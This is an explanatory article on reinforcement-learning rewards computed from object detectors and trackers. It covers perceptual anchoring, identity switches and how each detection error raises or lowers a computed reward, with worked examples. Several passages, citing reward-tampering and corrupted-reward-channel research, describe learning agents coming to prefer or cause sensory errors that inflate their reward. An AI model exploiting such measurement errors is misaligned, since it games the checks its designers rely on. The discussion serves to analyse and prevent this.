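# Rewards computed by a perception module that can misidentify objects

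## What does it mean for a reward to be computed from detected objects?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a robot or a game-playing program, learns from experience which actions bring the most reward. At each time step, the world is in some state, the agent takes an action, and it receives a number called the reward. The agent chooses its actions using a rule called a policy, which is usually a neural network. Training adjusts the policy to increase the total reward over time.

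Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues point out in *Reward Machines* (2020) that someone must program the reward function, even for an agent that acts in the physical world. In a simulator this is easy, because the software already holds the exact position of every object. A kitchen robot has no such record, so a programmer who wants to reward it for putting the red cup in the tray needs software that works out from camera images whether the cup is there. This software, the perception module, may be a detector, a tracker or a vision-language model (a network trained on images and text together). It turns sensor data into statements about objects, and the reward is computed from those statements, so errors in them can make the reward wrong. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), an early survey of ways learning systems can go wrong, counts this among the general causes of faulty rewards. A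 cleaning robot can confirm that an office is clean only through imperfect perception, so its designers may end up rewarding it according to the messes it sees.

### From the world to a number

Suppose a robot must put three cups in a tray while keeping away from a person. It earns +1 the first time each cup enters the tray and +5 the first time all three are in it. It loses 10 at every step at which the person is within one metre. A flawless run earns 8, and a single step too close to the person reduces that to −2.

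Computing the reward for one step takes several stages. The scene contains cups, a tray and a person, whose exact positions nobody has recorded. A camera takes an image of the scene, which leaves out anything hidden from view, such as a cup behind the robot's arm. A detector then processes the image and returns a list of detections. Each detection consists of a label such as "cup", a box or a mask (the set of pixels that belong to the object), and usually a confidence score.

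Each detection belongs to a single image. If a detector finds three cups in one image and three in the next, it produces six detections, with nothing to show which later cup matches which earlier one. A tracker links detections into tracks, each recording one object's identity and position over successive images. *SAM 3* (2025), which presents a model that finds and follows every object matching a text prompt, describes three steps. The tracker predicts where the masks from the previous frame should now be, the detector searches the new frame for objects that match the prompt, and a matching step pairs the predicted masks with the detected objects and updates the tracks. The matching step can assign the wrong identity, especially when an object has been out of sight. According to *Tracking the Unseen* (2026), even trackers with a learned memory for appearance have difficulty preserving identities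 when objects are fully hidden for a long time. Roboticists use the term "anchoring" for the problem of keeping a symbol such as "cup 2" tied to the same physical cup.

The software uses the tracks to compute propositions, which are statements that are either true or false at a given step, such as "cup 2 is in the tray" or "the person is within one metre". Both examples describe relations between objects, so evaluating them requires a geometric test as well as correct identification. The reward rule then takes the list of true propositions and returns a number, without using the image directly.

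### The intended reward and the computed reward

Call the rule f. Write s for the state of the world and L for the labelling function, the mapping from a situation to the propositions that really hold in it. The intended reward, which the rule would give with every object correctly identified, is then

f(L(s)).

The robot's software has no access to s. It has an observation o, here the camera images so far, and a perception module M that returns its own list of propositions. The computed reward, the one the robot actually receives, is

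f(M(o)).

The notation follows *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024), which distinguishes a true labelling function from a fallible model that uses only what the agent has observed.

Since the same f stands in both expressions, two quite different things can go wrong. Suppose the programmer forgot the words "once per cup". The robot could then lift a cup out of the tray and put it back for another point, as often as it liked. Perception would be perfect throughout, and the fault would lie in f. Now suppose the rule is as stated, two cups are in the tray, and M takes a jam jar beside them for the third. The robot has earned 2 so far. M reports three cups in the tray, and the rule brings the total to 3 + 5 = 8. This is a grounding error: a symbol in the rule, "cup 3", has become linked to the wrong object. The term also covers a symbol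 linked to no object at all, as when the tracker loses a cup. (M can err without confusing any objects, for instance by putting the person at 1.1 metres when the true distance is 0.9.)

"Intended" has a narrow sense here, because f(L(s)) includes any flaws in the rule. If the designer forgot to include "once per cup", f(L(s)) rewards behavior the designer does not want. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) uses the word more broadly, for rewards that encourage the task the designer has in mind. But it makes much the same distinction between a reward function that assigns high reward to the wrong states and one whose input misrepresents the state.

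They also give a practical reason why the line matters. A reward function is a program that takes a string of bits, so anyone can query it at will. The step from the world to that string is much harder to query because its input is a state of the world. In the cups task, each of three cups is in or out and a person is near or far, so a programmer can check all sixteen combinations in an afternoon, but M has to be right about every image the camera might deliver.

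### Rules with a memory

To give a point only once per cup, f needs a memory, because a cup's current position does not show whether f has already given a point for it. Researchers often supply this memory with a reward machine, a finite-state machine that gives reward as propositions become true in a given order. A finite-state machine is always in one of a fixed number of states and moves between them by fixed rules.

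The standard example is the task "fetch coffee, then go to the office", for which Toro Icarte and colleagues describe a machine with two states. In the first, the robot earns nothing, and the machine moves to the second state when the robot gets the coffee. In the second, the robot earns the reward by delivering the coffee to the office. The robot is therefore rewarded for reaching the office only if it got the coffee first. The cups task needs nine states, one for each of the eight sets of cups that have already earned their point and one for after the bonus. Nine states with sixteen combinations each make 144 cases, few enough to check by hand.

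Such machines are also becoming easier to write. *ARM-FM* (2025) uses foundation models, large networks trained for general purposes, to translate a plain-language description of a task into a reward machine. This automates the writing of f, but the machine still needs the truth values of its propositions, and on a physical robot those come from M.

Even if M is 99% accurate, many of its detections can be false when the object is rare. M's accuracy hardly matters in the original coffee task, where the office is a simulated grid and the labelling function looks up whether the robot stands on a marked cell. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (Parac, Nodari and colleagues, 2026) replaces that lookup with a sensor. The grid has 108 cells, two of them with coffee, and the sensor is right 99% of the time both when coffee is present and when it is absent. If 10,800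 readings are spread evenly over the grid, the sensor fires on 198 of the 200 taken at coffee cells and 106 of the 10,600 taken elsewhere. The chance that coffee is present when the sensor fires is therefore 198 in 304, or about 0.65.

So roughly one "coffee" signal in three is false, even though the sensor is right 99 times out of 100. The share of false signals grows as the event gets rarer, and designers often choose to reward rare events. In a reward machine, a false signal can also affect later rewards. If the machine had updated on the false signal, it would now be in its second state, and the next visit to the office would earn the reward without any coffee.

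### The agent's view and the payer's view

A learning robot can use perception both to choose its actions and to compute its reward, and a mistake has very different consequences in each case. Everitt and colleagues use separate symbols for the agent's observation and the reward function's observation.

Suppose the robot's own perception confuses jars with cups, but the reward is correct. The robot gets no reward when it puts a jar in the tray, so over many attempts training pushes the policy away from jars, provided its input contains some information that distinguishes them from cups. If instead the robot perceives objects correctly but the reward system counts jars as cups, the robot gets a point for each jar, and training reinforces the error instead of correcting it. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) also warn in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* that an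 agent may come to prefer states in which a sensory error gives it the maximum reward.

Both papers on noisy reward machines deal with the first of these places. Li and colleagues assume that the true rewards are available during training. They prove that the choice of perception module then does not change the best behaviour, though it can make that behaviour much easier or harder to learn. Parac and colleagues assume that the agent knows for certain when an episode has ended and whether it reached the goal, for example because a human supervisor judges it. These assumptions are reasonable where a person watches every attempt, but they exclude the case in which whatever assigns the reward is mistaken. Li and colleagues list removing their assumption as future work.

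Sometimes one perception module supplies both the policy's input and its reward. In *Dynamic Object Masks as Goal Representations for Visual Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, Shahriar, Wang and colleagues (2025) train robot arms to reach for a target using a camera mounted near the gripper. A detector such as Detic or Grounding DINO marks the target's pixels, and this mask goes into the policy's input to show it where to go. The size of the same mask can serve as the reward, because the target fills more of the picture as the arm gets closer. If p is the share of the image that the mask covers, the reward is 2/(1 + e^(−10p)) − 1, which is 0.46 when the mask covers a tenth of the image and 0.99 when it covers half. The programmer therefore doesn't have to measure the target's position in space. But if the detector masks the wrong object, the policy's input and its reward are wrong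 in the same way, so comparing them won't reveal the mistake.

Sharing observations between the agent and the reward function has the advantage that an agent that corrupts them also loses information it needs to act. Everitt and colleagues note that this restraint disappears when the reward function has a separate observation.

### A detector-based reward on a real robot

*Real-World Reinforcement Learning of Active Perception Behaviors* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives a recent example of the whole chain. A robot arm with a camera on its wrist searches shelves and cabinets for a toy pineapple or a toy duck. Once it finds the toy, π0, a general-purpose robot policy, takes over to grasp it. The search policy learns from recorded human demonstrations, and software computes a reward for each recorded frame.

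The system passes the wrist image to DINO-X, an open-world detector, which is not confined to a fixed list of object types. A second model, Grounded SAM, helps supply the target's mask. When the detector finds several candidates for the target, the system uses a colour mask to choose among them, which presumably helps little when a distractor has a similar colour to the target.

The reward has three terms, all defined on the image:

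- The distance term is 1 − tanh(10D/1000), where D is the distance in pixels, horizontal plus vertical, from the centre of the detected box to the centre of a target region in the upper middle of the picture. It is 1 when the two coincide and has already dropped to 0.24 at 100 pixels.
- The area term is the number of pixels in the mask, held between 1,000 and 50,000 and divided by 50,000. It favours viewpoints from which the object looks large.
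- The overlap term is 1 if the mask and a square of 128 by 128 pixels in the target region share more than 10% of the area that they cover together, and 0 otherwise.

The reward for a step is 0.5 times the first, plus 0.3 times the second, plus 10 times the third. The upper middle of the picture is the target because the gripper fills the lower half and π0 grasps best from that viewpoint.

This is sensible as a rule, but the weights make the reward depend almost entirely on one output of the perception module. The distance and area terms together add at most 0.8, while the overlap term adds 10. A single frame in which the detector places another toy's mask in the square therefore earns more reward than twelve frames with perfect distance and area scores.

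Hu and colleagues estimated how often this happened. Every episode starts with the target out of view, so a high early reward is suspicious. They flagged an episode as mislabelled if its reward exceeded 5 within the first 30% of its steps. Given the weights, a reward can exceed 5 only through the overlap term, so the count misses false masks that appear later or outside the square. It may also include a few episodes in which the robot found the toy quickly. They flagged 2.7% of episodes for the pineapple on the bookshelf, but 68.8% for the duck on the same kind of bookshelf with the same reward formula. The other datasets had between 6.0% and 23.8% of episodes flagged.

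The duck policy nevertheless learned to search. It scored 81.3% on a scale that gives credit for spotting, approaching and staying on the target, compared with 92.4% for the pineapple policy. π0 then grasped the toy in 44.4% of trials in both cases. These results are encouraging, but they come from 18 trials per task. In these search tasks, the policy also learned from recordings alone, so it could not discover the detector's errors by acting and collecting rewards.

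The two places where perception enters are only partly separate in this system. The policy receives the wrist image, recent gripper positions and a map of where the camera has already looked, but no output from the detector. The critic, a second network that estimates future reward and is used only during training, receives the same target mask that determines the reward. After training, an object detector also decides when to hand over to π0. Because it sometimes reports a target that is not there, Hu and colleagues had it check every five steps and required two detections in a row before the handover. The reward formula has no such safeguard and scores each frame on its own.

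## How do robots keep a symbol tied to the same physical object?

Coradeschi and Saffiotti (2000), in *Anchoring Symbols to Sensor Data*, were the first to give a general definition of anchoring. They defined it as linking a symbol to the sensor data that come from the object it names, and keeping that link correct over time. Every robot with a symbolic planner already needed to do this, but engineers had built a separate solution for each system. Coradeschi and Saffiotti applied their definition to both an unmanned aircraft for traffic surveillance and a mobile robot that navigated an office.

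Anchoring is part of the symbol grounding problem, the wider question of how symbols get their meaning. *A Review of Past and Future Trends in Perceptual Anchoring* (Coradeschi and Loutfi, 2008) limits anchoring to particular physical objects, as when a robot links "cup-22" to sensor data. Giving a meaning to "blue" or "difficult" belongs to the wider problem.

### What an anchor contains

The framework has individual symbols, which name particular objects, and predicate symbols such as "red" or "large", which describe them. It represents sensor data as percepts and attributes. A percept is a set of measurements that the system assumes come from a single object, such as the pixels in one region of an image. Attributes are a percept's measurable properties, such as colour, size and position.

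A predicate grounding relation lists which attribute values count as which predicate. In *Semantic Relational Object Tracking*, Persson, Zuidberg Dos Martires and colleagues (2019) give the example of an apple on a table. Their software computes a colour histogram of the part of the image showing the apple, and if the histogram peaks in its sixth bin, the apple counts as "red".

At each moment, the anchor for an object holds a symbol, a percept and a signature, which is the system's best current estimate of the object's properties. When the object goes out of sight, percepts stop arriving, but the anchor keeps the last known position and colour. It can also keep facts that don't come from the camera. Coradeschi and Loutfi describe a robot that patrols a corridor, drives up to each garbage can and samples its odour with an electronic nose. The anchor keeps the smell as new images replace old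 ones. The cups task depends on a stored fact of the same kind, namely whether cup 2 has already earned its point.

Systems also have to delete anchors at some point. In the corridor system, each anchor has a "life" value that falls whenever the robot fails to see the object where it expects it. The software deletes the anchor when the value reaches zero. Coradeschi and Loutfi call this a simple solution to a hard problem, because an unseen object may have left the corridor or the detector may have missed it.

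### Finding a gas bottle and not losing it

*Have another look* (Broxvall, Coradeschi and colleagues, 2004) explains the basic operations with a rescue robot that searches a burnt building for overheated gas bottles. The robot's planner has issued the action GoNear(b1), and it describes b1 as "a tall green gas bottle". The robot then needs three functions:

- Find compares the description with the percepts in the current image. If a region matches, Find creates an anchor that links b1 to it and records the bottle's position, which the steering routine uses.
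- Track updates that position from new images while the robot drives.
- Reacquire takes over if something blocks the view, and updates the anchor as soon as the bottle is visible again.

Find works top-down, from a description to a percept. Many systems also work bottom-up, using a function called Acquire. When a percept matches no existing anchor, Acquire creates one and gives it an arbitrary name, such as "Gar-36" for a garbage can. The tracker in the cups task is bottom-up in this sense, since it starts a track for whatever the detector reports.

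All of these functions depend on deciding whether a percept fits the symbol's description. *Perceptual Anchoring of Symbols for Action*, a follow-up by Coradeschi and Saffiotti (2001), added partial matches. A match is complete if the robot has observed every property in the description and they all agree. It is partial if every property observed so far agrees but at least one is still unknown. For example, if a robot looking for a gas bottle with a yellow mark sees a bottle with no mark on the near side, the match is partial because the mark may be on the far side.

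A description can be indefinite, like "a red cup", which any red cup satisfies, or definite, like "the cup in my office", which refers to one particular cup. Reacquire always uses a definite description because its purpose is to recover one particular object. Look-alikes cause trouble here because "the cup that I have seen before" refers to exactly one cup, but that cup may look the same as others.

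### Five cases

Broxvall and colleagues classify what can happen by counting the candidates that match completely and partially:

| Case | Candidates | Indefinite description | Definite description |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | Search elsewhere | Search elsewhere |
| 2 | Partial matches only | Look for the missing properties | Look for the missing properties |
| 3 | One complete match | Take it | Take it |
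| 4 | One complete match and some partial ones | Take the complete match | Take the complete match, or rule out the others first |
| 5 | Several complete matches | Take any of them | Looking again cannot help |

A second look can resolve cases 1, 2 and 4 because the robot lacks a fact that the camera might still supply. In case 5 with a definite description, the robot has already observed every property in the description, and more than one object has them all. The description therefore needs more detail, and Broxvall and colleagues leave open how to add it.

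When two objects match a description, a robot can ask a person which one is meant. Coradeschi and Loutfi describe a system that was asked for a green garbage can and found two identical ones. It asked the user to choose between the can behind and to the left of a red ball and the can behind and to the right of it. The user picked the first, the system added those relations to its description, and the search then returned a single can. A robot can also use an extra sensor. *Recovery Planning for Ambiguous Cases in Perceptual Anchoring* (Broxvall, Coradeschi and colleagues, 2005) describes a robot with an electronic nose, which could distinguish objects that look the same but smell different.

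### Planning a second look

When the robot meets one of the recoverable cases, it halts its main task and treats identification as a planning problem. Suppose b1 is a green gas bottle with a mark, and the robot sees two green bottles with no mark visible on either. It writes down three hypotheses. Either the first bottle has the mark and the second does not, or the reverse, or neither has it. The first two get a degree of possibility of 1.0 and the third gets 0.5. (These are not probabilities and need not add up to 1.)

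A planner called PTLplan then searches for a sequence of moves and observations that will distinguish the hypotheses. The resulting plan branches on what the robot sees. The robot drives to a new position and looks at a bottle. If it sees the mark, it links b1 to that bottle; otherwise, it drives to the next position. It may make this link only when one hypothesis about b1 remains. A more cautious version adds the hypothesis that both bottles have marks, in which case the robot links b1 to neither. After identifying b1, the robot resumes its main task.

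Broxvall and colleagues tried this on a wheeled robot with a colour camera, in a room with one or more gas bottles. In the simplest scenario, a green bottle stood in plain view, and the robot found it and drove up to it. In the second, something partly hid the bottle, so the robot had to search from several positions. In the third, the mark on a red bottle faced away from the robot, so the robot drove around until it saw the mark. The robot also coped when there was no mark, and when there were two bottles and only one had a mark.

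The last two scenarios tested whether the robot could recover an object it had already identified. In the fourth, it anchored the symbol b1 to a marked bottle beside an unmarked one, went out to the corridor and came back. By then it was too unsure of its location to use the bottle's stored position, and the mark was out of view, so it inspected both bottles and chose the right one. It also succeeded when the experimenters moved the bottles in its absence or brought in a new bottle.

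In the fifth scenario the two bottles were identical. The robot anchored one as b1, left the room and returned. It estimated its location mainly by odometry, which adds up its own movements, so small errors accumulated as it drove. When it returned, it could no longer tell from b1's stored position which bottle was b1, and inspecting the bottles could not have helped. The planner instead sent the robot to a fixed point where it could correct its location estimate, and the robot could then use the stored position to identify the right bottle. This remedy works only if the bottles stay where they were, because only their positions distinguished them.

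These runs show that the method can work, but Broxvall and colleagues do not report how many times they ran each scenario, so readers cannot estimate how often the method fails.

They also name three situations that their method does not handle. The description may be wrong, the object may have changed unpredictably (such as by being deformed), or the percept may be misleading, as when the robot takes a reflection for a coloured mark. Any of these can make the robot misjudge which case it is in. Suppose the robot wants a marked bottle, and light glints off an unmarked one while the real mark faces the wall. It now has one apparently complete match and one partial match. If the description is indefinite, the robot takes the complete match immediately and never makes a recovery plan. It looks again only when it is uncertain, so it does not recheck a mistaken match that it is confident about.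 The jam jar that the perception module counted as a third cup would be such a mistake.

### Which detection belongs to which object?

A tracker has to solve the same matching problem in every image, usually with numbers instead of descriptions. Engineers call this data association. The software computes a mismatch score for each existing track and new detection, such as the distance between them, then selects the one-to-one pairing with the lowest total. Ten tracks and ten detections can be paired in more than 3.6 million ways, but a standard algorithm, the Hungarian method, finds the pairing with the lowest total without trying them all.

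The cheapest pairing can still be wrong. Suppose the camera last saw cup A at position 4 and cup B at position 6. The cups cross behind a box and come to rest, with A now at 6 and B at 4. The next image contains two detections, one at each position, and the tracker compares them with the last known positions:

| Assignment | Cost for A | Cost for B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A at 4, B at 6 (wrong) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
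| A at 6, B at 4 (correct) | 2 | 2 | 4 |

A tracker that assumes no movement chooses the assignment with cost 0 and swaps the cups' identities. This is an identity switch, a tracking error in which an object gets another object's identity or a new one. It is hard to notice afterwards because each cup still has one track.

A tracker that extrapolates each cup's motion might do better here, since A was heading right and B was heading left. But the cups could have turned around behind the box and gone back to where they started. The camera would record the same images, so the extrapolating tracker would swap the cups' identities.

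Colour helps if the cups differ in colour. Suppose A is red, B is blue, and the tracker adds a penalty p whenever it pairs a track with a detection of another colour. The wrong assignment now has a total of 2p and the correct one still has a total of 4, so the tracker chooses correctly if p is greater than 2. If both cups are red, no penalty applies and the tracker still swaps them.

Knowledge about the world can correct some of a tracker's mistakes. In *Using Domain Knowledge to Correct Anchoring Errors in a Cognitive Architecture*, Mininger and Laird (2019) used a simple tracker that matches objects by position and volume and stores only the previous step. They added a reasoning component that keeps a second set of anchors, representing what the robot believes is there, and tries to explain any differences between the two sets. If a known block vanishes while another object obstructs the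 view, the robot keeps its anchor. If a known block vanishes and a "new" one appears with more than half its volume inside the old one's box, the robot restores the old name. Other rules handle anchors for objects that do not exist, several objects under one anchor, and one object under several anchors.

In Mininger and Laird's experiment, a robot arm had to find, for example, the heaviest of six foam blocks and place it on a goal region. The blocks' weights and temperatures were simulated, and the robot could learn them only by moving a block to a measuring area, so whenever it lost track of a block, it had to measure it again. After an initial search and five random moves, the researchers repeated the request and counted how many moves the robot needed.

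The version that relied on the tracker alone failed even when each block had its own place on the table. Failure meant making 30 moves without finding the right block. The arm hid each block while moving it, and the tracker lost track of which block it was. Telling the tracker where the arm had put each block fixed this easy layout, but the robot still struggled when it had to stack blocks. Adding rules about hidden objects let it complete the task in all four layouts, though it still had difficulty when the perception module merged or split blocks. The full version did well throughout. Each result is an average of only four runs, but the differences are large.

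Mininger and Laird acknowledge that their system cannot detect when the tracker has swapped two identifiers. In the example of the crossing cups, the robot believes that A is at 4 and B is at 6, and the tracker reports the same positions after the swap. The two sets of anchors agree, so the system finds no discrepancy to investigate.

### Keeping several possibilities open

When a robot can't tell from its images which cup is which, it can keep both possibilities until it has more evidence. Persson and colleagues trace this idea to 2010 work on probabilistic anchoring by Blodow and colleagues, which was intended for objects that disappear and reappear somewhere else. Elfring and colleagues followed in 2013 with multiple-hypothesis anchoring, which keeps several possible assignments of symbols to objects. After the cups cross, such a system would keep one hypothesis in which their names are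 swapped and another in which they are not, and a later clue such as a chipped rim could show which is correct.

The number of hypotheses grows quickly. If two cups cross out of sight ten times and nothing shows which is which, there are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible histories. Real systems have to discard or merge most of them. Persson and colleagues therefore loosely connected an anchoring system that keeps a record of every object to a probabilistic reasoner that handles the objects currently out of sight.

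The reasoner represents a hidden object as a set of possible positions and infers its movement from the objects still visible to the camera. In one demonstration, a hand covered an apple and moved it. The anchoring system alone lost track of "apple-1" and labeled the apple "apple-3" when it reappeared. With the reasoner's help, it recovered the label "apple-1" because the possible positions had moved with the hand. The combined system also tracked a small block through a shell game with three identical containers. Each demonstration used a single scene, and Persson and colleagues report no success rate.

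In this version, the reasoner passed only the average of the possible positions back to the anchor. This works when the positions are close together, but if a ball is equally likely to be under a cup at position 4 or one at position 6, the average is 5, where there is no cup. *Symbolic Learning and Reasoning with Noisy Data for Probabilistic Anchoring* (2020) removed this restriction by letting an anchor hold a distribution with several peaks.

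### Learning when two sightings are the same object

Persson and colleagues used machine learning to determine how much a change of position should count against a match compared with a change of colour. Their system compares each new percept with each stored anchor on five measures: object class, colour, position, size and the time since the last sighting. People labelled 5,400 such comparisons as the same object or not, including scenes with look-alikes and partly hidden objects. The best classifier, a support vector machine, was right on 96.4% of the comparisons held back for testing, and on 96.0% without the time measure.

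*SAILOR* (González-Santamarta, Rodríguez-Lera and colleagues, 2023) replaced the hand-designed colour comparison with a neural network that compares cropped images of the two sightings. The network combines the image comparison with object class, distance, relative size and elapsed time, and returns a score between 0 and 1. SAILOR scores every pairing of a new percept with a stored anchor, then uses the Hungarian method to match them. If a matched pair scores above 0.5, SAILOR updates the existing anchor. It creates a new anchor for each remaining percept.

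González-Santamarta and colleagues trained the network on indoor scenes with furniture (MOTFront), on street scenes (nuScenes), and on both together. They report more than 96% accuracy in every test, but high accuracy is easy to reach because most pairs of sightings show different objects. In the street test, only 1,789 of the 52,806 pairs show the same object twice, so a program that always answered "different" would be right 96.6% of the time without ever recognising an object.

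The separate counts for the street test are more informative:

| Training scenes | Same-object pairs recognised (of 1,789) | Different objects wrongly matched (of 51,017) |
|---|---|---|
| Indoor | 1,201 (67.1%) | 0 |
| Street | 1,685 (94.2%) | 192 |
| Both | 1,292 (72.2%) | 68 |

The network trained indoors was right on 98.9% of street pairs, yet it missed a third of the true matches. Adding street scenes to the indoor training data recovered only a little of that loss, and training on street scenes alone worked much better. Where the matching happens also affects which errors occur. A missed match can leave one object with two anchors, so a reward rule might count it twice, whereas a false match gives one object another's history. These tests measure only the matching network. González-Santamarta and colleagues describe only initial trials of the complete system on a physical robot, and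 they mention that the robot's noisy sensor calls for further development.

### Maps without a fixed list of objects

Older systems could recognise only the categories in their training data. For example, the object classifier that Persson and colleagues used covered 101 household categories and ranked the correct one first 73.4% of the time. Vision-language models have since made detection open-vocabulary, so a robot can search for almost anything a person can describe. Researchers increasingly combine these detectors with a 3D scene graph, a map whose nodes are objects and whose edges are relations such as "on" or "inside". *PORTER* (2026) describes this shift in its review of earlier work and presents the persistent identities in such graphs as a natural basis for a robot's memory.

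Each node does much the same job as an anchor. In *OpenSplatGraph* (2026), a node stores a lasting identifier, a label, a centre point, a bounding box and a confidence score. The system assigns new detections to existing nodes one-to-one, using labels and the distance between centre points. The label distinguishes a cup from a jar but not from another cup, so this method would have the same problem as before if two cups crossed out of sight.

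Other recent systems use different evidence to identify objects. *TRACKGRAPH* (2026) tracks each object's mask from image to image before adding the object to the map, whereas comparable methods decide identity from the 3D reconstruction and the robot's estimated position. This should help when the position estimate is poor, as it was for the robot with the two identical gas bottles. *Spatiotemporal Knowledge Graphs as Persistent Scene Memory for Embodied Question Answering* (2025) handles video segments that may have no view in common. A language model uses a text description of each object and its surroundings to classify the object as new or already in the graph. The surroundings can distinguish two identical cups if one is on the shelf and the other is in the sink, but only until somebody moves them.

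Researchers have also started to test how these maps handle changes the robot doesn't see. In experiments for *LOST-3DSG* (2026), some objects moved or disappeared while outside the robot's field of view, and the system had to update its graph without losing the identities of the rest. The most complex scene had 21 objects, whose descriptions took up only 3,297 bytes, so storage is hardly an obstacle. *PBD-AG* (2026) uses uncertainty in its map to choose what to inspect, a modern version of the second look of 2004. Its tests include a measure of how often the map wrongly reports an object as absent.

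Recent work has also returned to the older idea of planning over several hypotheses. *Bridging Learned Visual Perception and Symbolic Belief-Space Planning via Probabilistic Grounding* (2026) uses a vision-language model to estimate how likely each statement about the scene is to be true, then gives those estimates to a standard planner. The robot does not yet plan extra observations based on how much information they would provide. The paper leaves this and tests on physical robots to future work.

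Robots still select the wrong object despite better recognition. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, lists picking the wrong cup as a typical grounding failure. According to the survey, training on images and text teaches a model what many things are called but does not directly determine how accurately a robot will locate the particular object it needs.

In all of this work the robot does better when it makes the right match. The rescue robot's planner aims to identify objects, so the robot will drive around a bottle to look for a mark. The arm with the foam blocks needs extra moves whenever it loses track of a block's identity. Wrong matches come from poor views, drifting position estimates and objects that look alike, and no reward in these systems gives the robot an incentive to cause one. A policy trained on a reward computed from the anchors could have that incentive,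 because a wrong match might raise its reward.

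## What does each kind of identification error do to the reward?

The harm from a perception error depends partly on how the programmer wrote the reward rule. In the cups task, the robot earns +5 the first time all three cups are in the tray. The programmer could code this condition in two natural ways. A counting rule gives the bonus when the perception module reports at least three cups in the tray, and a no-exceptions rule gives it when the module reports no cup outside the tray. The two rules are equivalent when the scene contains exactly three cups and perception is perfect.

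They come apart once perception fails. Suppose two cups are in the tray and the third is still on the table. Suppose also that the software awards the one-point rewards by track, so that each track earns a point the first time it is in the tray. The intended total at this stage is 2. One error of each kind changes the computed total as follows:

| Error | Counting rule | No-exceptions rule |
|---|---|---|
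| None | 2 | 2 |
| The robot's arm hides the third cup | 2 | 7 |
| The third cup merges with a cup in the tray | 2 | 7 |
| A cup in the tray splits into two | 8 | 3 |
| A cup in the tray gets a new identity | 3 | 3 |
| The detector labels a bowl in the tray "cup" | 8 | 3 |

When the arm hides the third cup, the module reports two cups, both in the tray. No reported cup is outside the tray, so the no-exceptions rule adds 5. An anchor that kept the hidden cup's last known position would prevent this, provided the software did not delete it too soon. In the extreme case, the camera is blocked. If the module then reports no cups at all, the robot earns the bonus without having moved anything, because there is still no reported cup outside the tray. Python's "all" function likewise returns "True" for an empty list.

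Merging has the same effect when the third cup stands just behind the tray and the detector draws one box around it and a cup in front. But merging can also lower the reward. Suppose the robot finishes the job by stacking the third cup inside the second, and the detector detects the stack as one cup. The intended total is now 8. The no-exceptions rule gives 7 because the third cup's point is never added, while the counting rule still counts two cups and stays at 2.

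Splitting happens when the detector counts one object as two, for example by mistaking a cup's handle for a second cup. The extra track earns a point and brings the total to the three cups that the counting rule requires.

A new identity adds only one point in the table, but the error can recur. Each time the arm passes in front of the tray, the tracker may lose a cup and then start a new track for it. If this happens to one cup on 20 passes, the robot gets 20 extra points and has 22 in total, although doing the job perfectly earns only 8. A reward machine with three fixed cup names would cap the reward at 8. The software would still have to decide which name to give a reappearing cup, and a wrong choice could earn the missing cup's point.

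An identity switch between two cups does less harm in this task. If the tracker swaps the names of cup 2, which is in the tray, and cup 3, which is not, the robot immediately earns cup 3's point. The robot then earns nothing when the real cup 3 arrives under the name "cup 2", so the total is one point too high until the robot finishes and correct afterwards. The switch affects neither version of the bonus, because both treat the cups as interchangeable. However, it could produce the wrong reward under a rule about one particular cup, such as the one containing somebody's medicine.

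Failing to detect the person distorts the reward the most. If the detector misses the person for three steps that should each carry a 10-point penalty, the robot avoids losing 30 points, nearly four times what it can earn from the cups. If the detector mistakes a coat on a chair for a person, the robot loses 10 points for every step it spends nearby.

### Which errors raise the reward?

Some conditions can only become true when the module reports more objects, such as "there is a cup in the tray". Others can only become true when it reports fewer, such as "there is no cup outside the tray". "All cups are in the tray" belongs with the second example because it has the same meaning. A penalty reverses the direction once more:

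| Rule | A false detection can make the reward | A missed object can make the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Reward if a cup is in the tray | Too high | Too low |
| Reward if no cup is outside the tray | Too low | Too high |
| Penalty if a person is near | Too low | Too high |
| Penalty if there is no lid on the pot | Too high | Too low |

With ordinary rewards, false positives make the robot's total too high. Missed objects do the same with penalties, because the robot escapes a penalty it should have received, and with rewards for "no" or "all" conditions. The lid example combines a penalty with a "no", so the two reversals cancel and false positives again make the total too high. A few conditions fit neither pattern. If the module detects an extra cup that isn't there, "exactly three cups are in the tray" becomes true when the tray holds two cups and false when it holds three.

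The average size of the effect is easy to work out for a reward or penalty that applies at every step. Let p be the share of steps at which a statement is true, m the probability that the module misses it when it is true, and q the probability that the module reports it when it is false. If the statement is worth w points, the computed reward exceeds the intended reward by an average of

w[(1 − p)q − pm]

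per step. Take a run of 200 steps in which the person is close for 10 of them, with m = 10% and q = 1%. The intended penalty is 100 points. On average the detector misses one of the 10 dangerous steps, which saves the robot 10 points, and raises 1.9 false alarms in the other 190, which cost it 19. The computed penalty is 109.

The robot loses an average of 9 points instead of 10 for a step next to the person, and the excess in the total penalty comes from steps at which it did nothing wrong. A designer who checked only the total might conclude that the detector errs on the side of caution. Even a correct total is weak evidence that the reward is correct, because undeserved penalties at some steps can offset penalties that are too small at others.

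### Errors that outlast the image

The penalty for being near the person is computed afresh at every step, so it resumes if the detector finds the person again. A reward machine does not recover from errors this way. When a split cup triggers the bonus, the machine moves to its final state and stays there, even if the detector gets the next image right. The robot keeps its 8 points and gets nothing more for putting the real third cup in the tray.

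Missed objects usually do less lasting damage in such a machine. A cup in the tray tends to stay there, so a detector that misses it in one image can still detect it in the next. If the detector misses it 10% of the time and the misses are independent, the chance of five misses in a row is 1 in 100,000. Missing a brief event can do lasting damage. If the task requires the robot to press a button and the detector misses the press, the machine stays in its old state, and the robot earns nothing for the steps that follow even if it performs them perfectly.

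A single false positive is enough to produce an unearned reward, so the risk grows with the number of steps. If false positives occur independently at a rate e per step, the chance of at least one in n steps is 1 − (1 − e)ⁿ. For e = 1% and n = 200, that is about 87%. Reducing e to 0.1% still leaves an 18% chance. Keeping the chance below 1% over 200 steps requires a rate of no more than about one false positive per 20,000 steps.

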